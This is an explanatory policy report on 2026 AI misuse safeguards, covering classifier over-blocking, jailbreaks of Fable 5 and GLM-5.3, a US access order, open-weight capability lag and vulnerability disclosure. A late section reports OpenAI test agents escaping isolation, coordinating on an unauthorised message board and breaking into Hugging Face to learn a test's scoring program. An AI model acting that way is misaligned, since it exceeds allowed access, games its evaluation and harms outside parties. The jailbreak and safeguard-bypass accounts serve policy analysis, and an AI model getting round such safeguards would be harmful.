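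Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking more requests than it thinks are dangerous. Its classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that a slightly misjudged request is still blocked. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and in biology it blocked almost everything. It says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

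An example with invented figures shows why classifiers so often block legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives a million security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A strict classifier catches 99 of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest. A looser one catches 90 and wrongly blocks 0.2 per cent.

| Setting | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 1 | About 20,000 |
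| **Loose** | 10 | About 2,000 |

Under the strict setting, about 200 legitimate requests get blocked for every malicious one, even though the classifier is right about 98 per cent of the time. Moving from loose to strict stops nine more malicious requests and adds about 18,000 wrong blocks, so it is worth doing only if one malicious request causes more harm than 2,000 wrong blocks. If a wrong block wastes $5 of an engineer's time, that threshold is $10,000. Many break-ins cost more than that, and an epidemic would cost far more, which is a fair argument for being stricter in biology than in cybersecurity. Passing blocked requests to a less capable model also reduces the harm of a wrong block, because the user still gets some help. But the estimate of harm from a malicious request should include only what the attacker couldn't have done with another model.

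Measured rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average includes sessions spent on unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters or planning holidays. If one session in 20 concerned security or biology, the safeguards could have triggered in nearly all of those and the average would still be below 5 per cent. The reported figure also counts correct and mistaken blocks together.

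A small unofficial test better shows what a student would have experienced. The tester gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic set, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology. It blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The tester deliberately included several sensitive subjects, so the 36 per cent block rate doesn't represent ordinary use, but a classifier that blocks all 15 high-school biology questions is clearly far too broad.

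The rates then fell quickly. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. In September Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions in the company's coding tool by about 60 per cent per session. Fable 5.2, released in November, cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. These figures all come from Anthropic, and they may not be comparable because they cover different products. If they are comparable, Fable now blocks about 16 per cent as many cybersecurity requests as it did before September, and about 9 per cent as many biology requests as it did at launch.

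A classifier can block less without becoming more accurate. Part of September's drop in blocks came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. That is a reasonable concession to defenders, but it could also help attackers, who have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1, and that claim matters more than the number of blocks.

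The remaining burden falls on specialists. In August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5, so professionals could not use Fable for biology research or drug development. Anthropic has since set up a verification programme for life scientists, but it had enrolled only its first participants by September. Security companies have made similar complaints. In SecurityBrief US, Mark Lambert of the software company ArmorCode argued that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI" while defenders had to work with weaker tools. ArmorCode has verified access and an interest in promoting it, but the disadvantage Lambert describes is real wherever attackers can use another model.

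Users can at least work around a block if they know about it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction on requests about developing advanced AI models, and did not tell users when it applied. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then made the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden restriction may be harder for an attacker to study, but it also stops honest users from reporting the mistakes that the developer needs to know about to correct the classifier.

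### How well safeguards hold

Developers are adding safeguards partly because they can't show that their models are safe without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests failed to rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks that year, though most of these efforts remain voluntary.

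People can defeat every current safeguard to some degree. A technique for doing this is called a jailbreak. Most jailbreaks unlock one particular behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and didn't find one. One external partner found that the model complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

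The main reason for caution is that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing period, according to Anthropic. A thousand hours without success is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because skilled testers may get further in a short time than many less skilled ones do in a long one. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that its monitoring catches them before anyone can use them at scale. A sensible way to measure a safeguard's strength is therefore to compare the effort a skilled team needs to break it with the time the developer needs to notice and respond.

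Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model. This weakens tests of refusal training, which depends on the model's own behaviour, but probably matters less for tests of classifiers, which are separate systems.

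### Why open-weight models are harder to protect

Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when people run published weights on their own computers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can easily remove it. Removing dangerous material from the data before training is harder to undo, because a user would have to supply knowledge that the model never had. Doing so takes data, skill and computing power, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a smaller one for a government laboratory.

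Publication also can't be undone. A developer that discovers a serious jailbreak in a hosted model can retrain the classifier or switch the model off, but it can't recall published weights from other people's computers. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights should therefore consider how the model would behave without its safeguards. Even if the weights stay private, distillation can transfer some of a model's capabilities to a rival model that has no safeguards.

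### The access order of June 2026

Anthropic had to switch off a hosted model three days after launching it. On 12 June, the company received a US government export control directive that, by Anthropic's account, required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

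The directive did not cover Americans. But it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In their tests, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code.

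Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's own list of these includes giving government evaluators earlier access to new models and telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

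Nearly all the public detail about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it minor. Officials who learn of a jailbreak three days after a launch can't know how far it reaches, and a short suspension while they find out is defensible. But nationality was a poor proxy for the risk, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and the order cut off foreign defenders along with foreign attackers. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the resolution but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as Paubox reports. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process based on technical facts.

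Other developers can expect similar demands. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A developer with such controls could obey the next order without cutting off everyone, but it would have to collect identity documents from many people who pose no risk.

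### Choosing a restriction and noticing when it fails

A developer should first compare its model with what is already available. If the model is well ahead, a staged release gives defenders time they would not otherwise have. If rivals offer much the same capability, strict limits burden users just as much but prevent less harm, so the money may do more good downstream. The developer should also consider how severe the worst outcome could be. Loose limits followed by quick correction are tolerable for phishing, where a victim can often recover the money, but not for help with a pathogen. Whatever the developer restricts, it should give vetted users a way to get access on the same day. Anthropic blocked nearly all use of its model for biology in June and was still enrolling its first life scientists in September, so researchers spent the summer without the model's help in their own field.

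After release, the developer needs a way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it

The June jailbreak would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The scale alone would not have settled the dispute, because officials would still have had to trust that comparison or repeat it.

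Some warning signs appear before anyone has reported a serious attack.

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Skilled testers get past each new version faster | The safeguards are falling behind the model or the people attacking it |
| One technique works on many kinds of task | Blocking a single behaviour won't repair the failure |
| A technique that once took expertise circulates publicly | Many more people can now use it |
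| Blocks fall, but no new test shows what gets through | The developer has loosened the rules without improving the classifier |
| An approved account starts doing unfamiliar work | The vetting failed, or someone has stolen the account |
| Outsiders find misuse before the developer does | The monitoring is missing it |

Outside researchers, rather than victims, found the June bypass. Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

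## Estimating how long society has to adapt

Limits on a model give society time to adapt only until someone not bound by them has a model as good. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins once defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when the capability becomes widely available. Hospitals, banks and governments can use the buffer to prepare.

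A buffer starts with a clear forecast, so it can begin before the dangerous model exists. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Governments and developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying when everybody gets the capability, and testers can lengthen it by spotting the capability earlier. Earlier testing doesn't restrict anyone, but it helps only if someone acts on the warning.

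Toner's suggestions for using the time include teaching operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face, building the newest models' skills into ordinary defensive software, and stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. Many of them don't involve AI.

### Why a fixed level of capability is hard to hold back

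Toner separates policies that aim at the frontier, meaning whatever the most advanced models can do at the time, from policies that aim at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government focused on the frontier has only a few companies to watch. But the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly once someone has built it. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because an attacker who wants to black out a city needs only a model capable enough to help, even if better ones exist.

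The price of GPT-3's performance fell about tenfold in two years. If the cost of a dangerous capability fell at the same rate, then after *t* years it would be

cost(t) = first cost × 10^(−t/2)

The table applies this to a capability that costs $100 million to reach the first time. That figure is invented, and the right-hand column is a guess.

| Years after the first model | Cost of matching it | Who could afford to |
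|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | A few large AI developers |
| 2 | $10 million | Many start-ups and most governments |
| 4 | $1 million | Universities, mid-sized companies, organised criminals |
| 6 | $100,000 | Small firms and some individuals |

Suppose a government requires a licence for any training run that costs more than $50 million. The rule covers this capability at first, but two years later it no longer does because the training cost has fallen below the threshold. The government can lower the threshold to $5 million and then to $500,000, but each reduction brings in many more organisations that have no interest in hacking, and the government still has to find the few that do. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

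Even this calculation is too optimistic for the regulator, since it assumes that every new user has to train a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users pay only to run it, which is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

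### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to estimate when a buffer will end is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. A tester finds the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and calculates the time between their release dates. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

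AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours in total. The two open-weight models AISI tested were V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the latter made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The table combines AISI's results with one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2 on abilities other than hacking.

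| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| **GLM-5.2** | Attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| **GLM-5.2** | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

So a single model can have three different lags. The full spread is wider still, because on the simulated network V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that its figures apply only to hacking. Planners therefore can't reliably use them to estimate when a biological risk will arrive.

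A second warning, which matters more for Mythos Preview, is that the lag describes how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed models released up to February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April and were some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI says its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will make similar jumps.

The software around a model can also change the date, so a buffer can end without anyone releasing a new model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes an evaluation by the company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security challenges, level with some setups built on closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 when Graphistry ran it inside its own purpose-built tool. Toner worries that a new technique in attackers' hands could suddenly make widely available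 models much better at hacking.

### Did the estimate work for Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding the lags gives a range for when an open-weight model should have caught up:

7 April + 4 months = 7 August

7 April + 7 months = 7 November

In July, shortly before that range began, the leading candidate was still well short. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before the planned release of its weights. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must build a working attack that exploits a known flaw in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's choosing, which Kimi K3 did not achieve on any of the 41 flaws and the most capable closed models achieved on about 20. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview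 had completed it in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

Then, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai released the weights around the end of the month, a little under five months after Mythos Preview's announcement.

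In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the buffer was over, writing that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the figures behind this conclusion. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Although Anthropic has an interest in showing that rivals' open-weight models are dangerous, it has no obvious interest in showing that one equals its own restricted model.

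Other measurements differ on how close GLM-5.3 came. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate that it trailed leading US systems by about four months. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview appeared. But Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. That would match it with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

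By December, then, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, but it is much less clear that any had matched it in all its capabilities. If Barry's lag held, a full match was due in October or early November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws that a security firm had planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models. None of the five came from Anthropic, so the test doesn't settle whether an open-weight model had fully matched Mythos Preview.

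The method did reasonably well for such a crude one. It predicted August to November, and the clearest match came at the end of August. This may have been luck, since AISI had said that the lag might not hold after a jump. The date also depends on which test planners use to define the capability, and their choice should depend on the harm they are concerned about. A browser maker should care about ExploitBench. The simulated network is probably more relevant to a hospital, because an intruder has to move between machines to reach patients' records.

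Choosing the most impressive model as the threshold can be a mistake too. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points out that most criminal hacking is not held up by any single difficult task. Criminals could gain a great deal from a weaker model that helps with many stages of an attack and runs privately on their own machines. On that view, the buffer for ordinary crime had ended by June, regardless of Mythos Preview. Saxe's argument is harder to test because it doesn't depend on a benchmark, but it identifies a level of capability at which harm could begin.

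Planners should generally assume the early end of the range. Suppose a hospital began a six-month programme to replace its oldest systems on 7 April. With a seven-month lag it would finish a month early, and with a four-month lag it would be exposed for two months. It can't know in April which lag will apply, so it should start with whatever reduces the danger within weeks. Planners should also treat the end date with some caution, because attackers can use the time organisations take to install repairs. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes.

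The next buffer has already begun. In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cost more than halved from one version to the next. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used a lag of four to six months to predict that comparable open-weight models would appear during 2027. Counting that lag from 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, gives early January to early March 2027.

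That date is for a capability shown under test conditions, and real break-ins may be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

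### Whether to stop the spread or prepare for it

If buffers last only months, one response is to try to make them much longer. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued for nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands for years or indefinitely. As Toner describes it, their plan is to track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models against theft, and build safeguards into the models themselves.

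The reasoning behind such a plan is fairly strong. Enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try, present defences can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. Toner accepts these points but disagrees that strict nonproliferation is the only answer. She argues that as a given AI capability gets cheaper to reach, the controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. For example, chip export controls can limit who builds a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone using eight chips in a basement.

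A supporter of nonproliferation can reply that imperfect restrictions on access are better than none while a vaccine is still in development. Toner largely agrees, provided the restrictions are temporary. She favours keeping frontier models private for a time and delaying open-weight equivalents. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many say they mean a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, explicitly want to prevent access indefinitely. Supporters sometimes add that the newest models can defend against anything weaker, so whoever has them can protect everyone else. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but someone still has to build and deploy those defences.

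The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's risks are unusual enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three features:

- it restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before there is evidence of the harm
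- it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm
- it bypasses the normal process of making law

By that standard the US government's access order of June 2026 was close to the extreme. It responded to a jailbreak with no reported victims, cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and took effect immediately on the executive's authority. It may also have helped the spread it was meant to slow. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the shutdown had created an opening for Chinese rivals.

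Kapoor and Narayanan accept some limits. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time, and export controls on chips as a modest one. But they think nonproliferation can provide a few months at most, so the urgent priority is resilience. They also consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it everywhere at once, and the damage would be greater in a society that had relied on it and neglected its other defences.

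Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws in other software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them free. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. Software became safer without any extraordinary restriction on who could have the tools.

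The precedent gives more support for sharing tools that find flaws than for sharing tools that exploit them. A fuzzer reports that a program has crashed, and a skilled person has to turn the crash into an attack. GLM-5.3 can do much of that work itself. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that language models add to decades of tools that already exceeded what any unaided person could do. They admit that earlier transitions were not "smooth or painless". When malicious software first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time, and they acknowledge that governments have invested little in resilience.

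Thompson's argument against resilience and the buffer is stronger when nobody foresees the capability. He stresses that new abilities can emerge that even the developers did not know about, and a hospital can't prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. General measures such as backups and spare staff still help, but work on a specific defence can't begin until somebody finds the capability, which may happen only after the model is in use.

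Z.ai also defends wide access, arguing that restriction leaves out the defenders who most need help. Baptista and Chen report that it said small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, without a few companies deciding who gets them. It added systems to screen requests and trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious ones, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Z.ai's two-week delay extended the buffer very slightly. After that, attackers and small defenders had the same tool, but defenders still had to get maintenance windows approved before they could install fixes.

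For hacking, the events of 2026 favor preparation over long-term nonproliferation. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but within five months an open-weight model matched it at one of its most dangerous skills. The restriction was still worthwhile because partners with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. The case for longer controls is stronger where a single successful attack could start an epidemic, because society adapts more slowly and the harm is irreversible, which makes each month of delay more valuable. But falling costs weaken those controls too, so the controls can't replace work on vaccines and detection.

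### Slowing the frontier itself

Some people accept that dangerous capabilities will spread but think society adapts too slowly to keep up, so they want developers to produce them more slowly. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries.

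Unlike nonproliferation, which delays copies, pacing delays the first model to have a capability. If defenders already know what is coming and every serious developer waits one or two years, a buffer of four to seven months becomes one of 16 to 31 months, in which a hospital could replace a good deal of equipment.

The condition about every serious developer is hard to meet. Suppose the leading company would reach a capability in January and an open-weight developer would reach it in June. If only the leader waits a year, the open-weight developer may get there first, and defenders would then lose the five months' notice they would have had. But if the open-weight developer depends on copying the leader's methods or training on its model's answers, it will slow down too, and everyone gains time. Both kinds of dependence exist, but nobody knows how much of the followers' progress comes from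 them. This is a good reason for Amodei to include cooperation between countries. Anthropic could commit on its own only to the outside evaluators, and they would not slow frontier development by themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan would probably count compulsory pacing as extraordinary, since it restricts companies before any harm has occurred. They could also object that a government that has neglected its hospitals for a decade may neglect them during the extra year too, leaving them with the same old computers when the new capabilities arrive. Supporters of pacing could cite Toner in reply. She accepts that several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and thinks the outlook would then be poor. If fast progress brings those conditions, good planning alone won't be enough. An agreement to slow down would be most useful if it set out what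 each government had to finish before development sped up again.

### Harm that comes before diffusion

The adaptation buffer assumes that the danger comes from people who do not yet have the model. Toner excludes takeover, in which an AI system acts against human control, because society has long experience with new tools reaching bad actors but none with machines more capable than people. The lag between closed and open-weight models does not help predict when such a system might act. The frontier developer has the most capable system first, so the risk of takeover may be greatest before anyone else can use it.

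An incident in July 2026 showed a limited version of this problem. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. The testing organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

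OpenAI itself was running these agents, so the capability did harm outside the company before any criminal had obtained them or any rival had copied them. Estimating how many months open-weight models would take to catch up would have given Hugging Face no useful warning. Vetting customers and delaying release would not have helped either, because both apply only after a developer decides to let other people use a model.

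The measures that could have helped are ones the developer has to take: isolating the test better, monitoring messages between agents, and giving staff the authority to stop a run. Hugging Face discovered and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused it. A developer testing a model for hacking ability should therefore decide before the test begins how it will respond to an escape, including whom it will call outside the company.

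## Finding and repairing software flaws before a model is released

When the danger comes from people who don't yet have the model, delaying its release is only as useful as the repairs defenders finish during the delay. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both used their models to get widely used software repaired in time, and both found flaws faster than people could fix them.

### From a scan to a published fix

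The work usually goes in this order:

1. A model reads the code and lists places where it suspects a flaw. At this stage they are only candidates.
2. A researcher reproduces the flaw by making a test copy of the program crash or misbehave.
3. The researcher judges its severity (low, medium, high or critical) from what an attacker could do with it.
4. The researcher reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the software.
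5. A maintainer writes a patch, sometimes starting from one that the model suggested.
6. The maintainer tests that the attack now fails and that the rest of the program still works.
7. The maintainer releases the new version and publishes an advisory, often with a number from the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

AI has made finding software flaws easy enough for a hobbyist. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, who runs the technology side of a robotics start-up, gave GPT-5.6 Sol code where he had once found a bug and asked for others "as bad or worse". Within two hours he had used it to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported the flaw to the project that maintains the code, which issued a patch.

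Under a convention called coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software maker privately and allows time for a patch, usually up to 90 days, before publishing the details. Secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers while the maker works, and the deadline stops the maker from delaying the patch indefinitely.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the company's own disclosure policy. Anthropic may extend its usual deadline by 14 days if a maintainer is making progress, but it aims for seven days if attackers are already using a critical flaw. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, it generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

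Some researchers think AI has made the 90-day disclosure window pointless. In The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), Himanshu Anand argues that secrecy protects nobody when ten unrelated researchers can find the same bug within six weeks and an AI can turn a patch into a working attack in half an hour. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument from Anil Madhavapeddy, who says AI agents can use public clues about a flaw to build attacks on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* supports Anand's claim about the speed of attacks, reporting that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

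Secrecy has become less reliable, but a shorter disclosure deadline helps users only if it leads to a faster repair. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance each week of finding a flaw on their own. Over 13 weeks, the chance that they find it is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 per cent. If the maintainer releases a patch after two weeks, the chance that attackers found the flaw first is only about 10 per cent. But if the researcher publishes the flaw after two weeks and there is no patch, any attacker can learn about it.

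A case from PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, supports keeping some secrecy. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, which another firm, Wiz, found independently. Maintainers and security companies spent two months on the repair, and firms such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the announcement. Secrecy was useful here, although a criminal could also have found the flaw during that time.

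### Who took part in Project Glasswing

IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that the first defenders to get Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing included 12 named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other operators of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that $2.5 million of the cash went to open-source security work through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits can cover scanning code and drafting patches, but not maintainers' wages.

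On 2 June, Anthropic announced roughly 150 further partners, including organisations in power, water and healthcare, which had little representation in the first group (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the new partners were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

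By then, the original partners had found at least 10,000 flaws in their own software, all rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Anthropic withheld most of the details to protect users of unpatched software, so outsiders can't check the 10,000 figure.

### The open-source results in May

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. wolfSSL has since patched it.

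The table gives the position on 22 May 2026.

| What Anthropic counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that researchers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates that were valid | 1,587 |
| Assessed candidates that researchers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that maintainers had received reports of | about 530 |
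| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 |

The rows don't follow a single group of flaws through successive stages. At some maintainers' request, Anthropic had sent them 1,129 findings without waiting for an assessment. The model had rated 175 of these high or critical, and those 175 appear to count towards the 530. Dividing 530 by 1,094 therefore doesn't give the share of confirmed flaws that Anthropic had reported. The patch rate can be calculated by dividing 75 by 530, which gives about 14 per cent.

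Anthropic also applied its confirmation rate of 62.4 per cent to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that nearly 3,900 were high or critical. This assumes that the unassessed candidates were as likely to be confirmed as the assessed ones. If researchers assessed the most convincing candidates first, the true number is lower.

All these figures are Anthropic's own. Six outside security firms did most of the assessments, but Anthropic engaged them.

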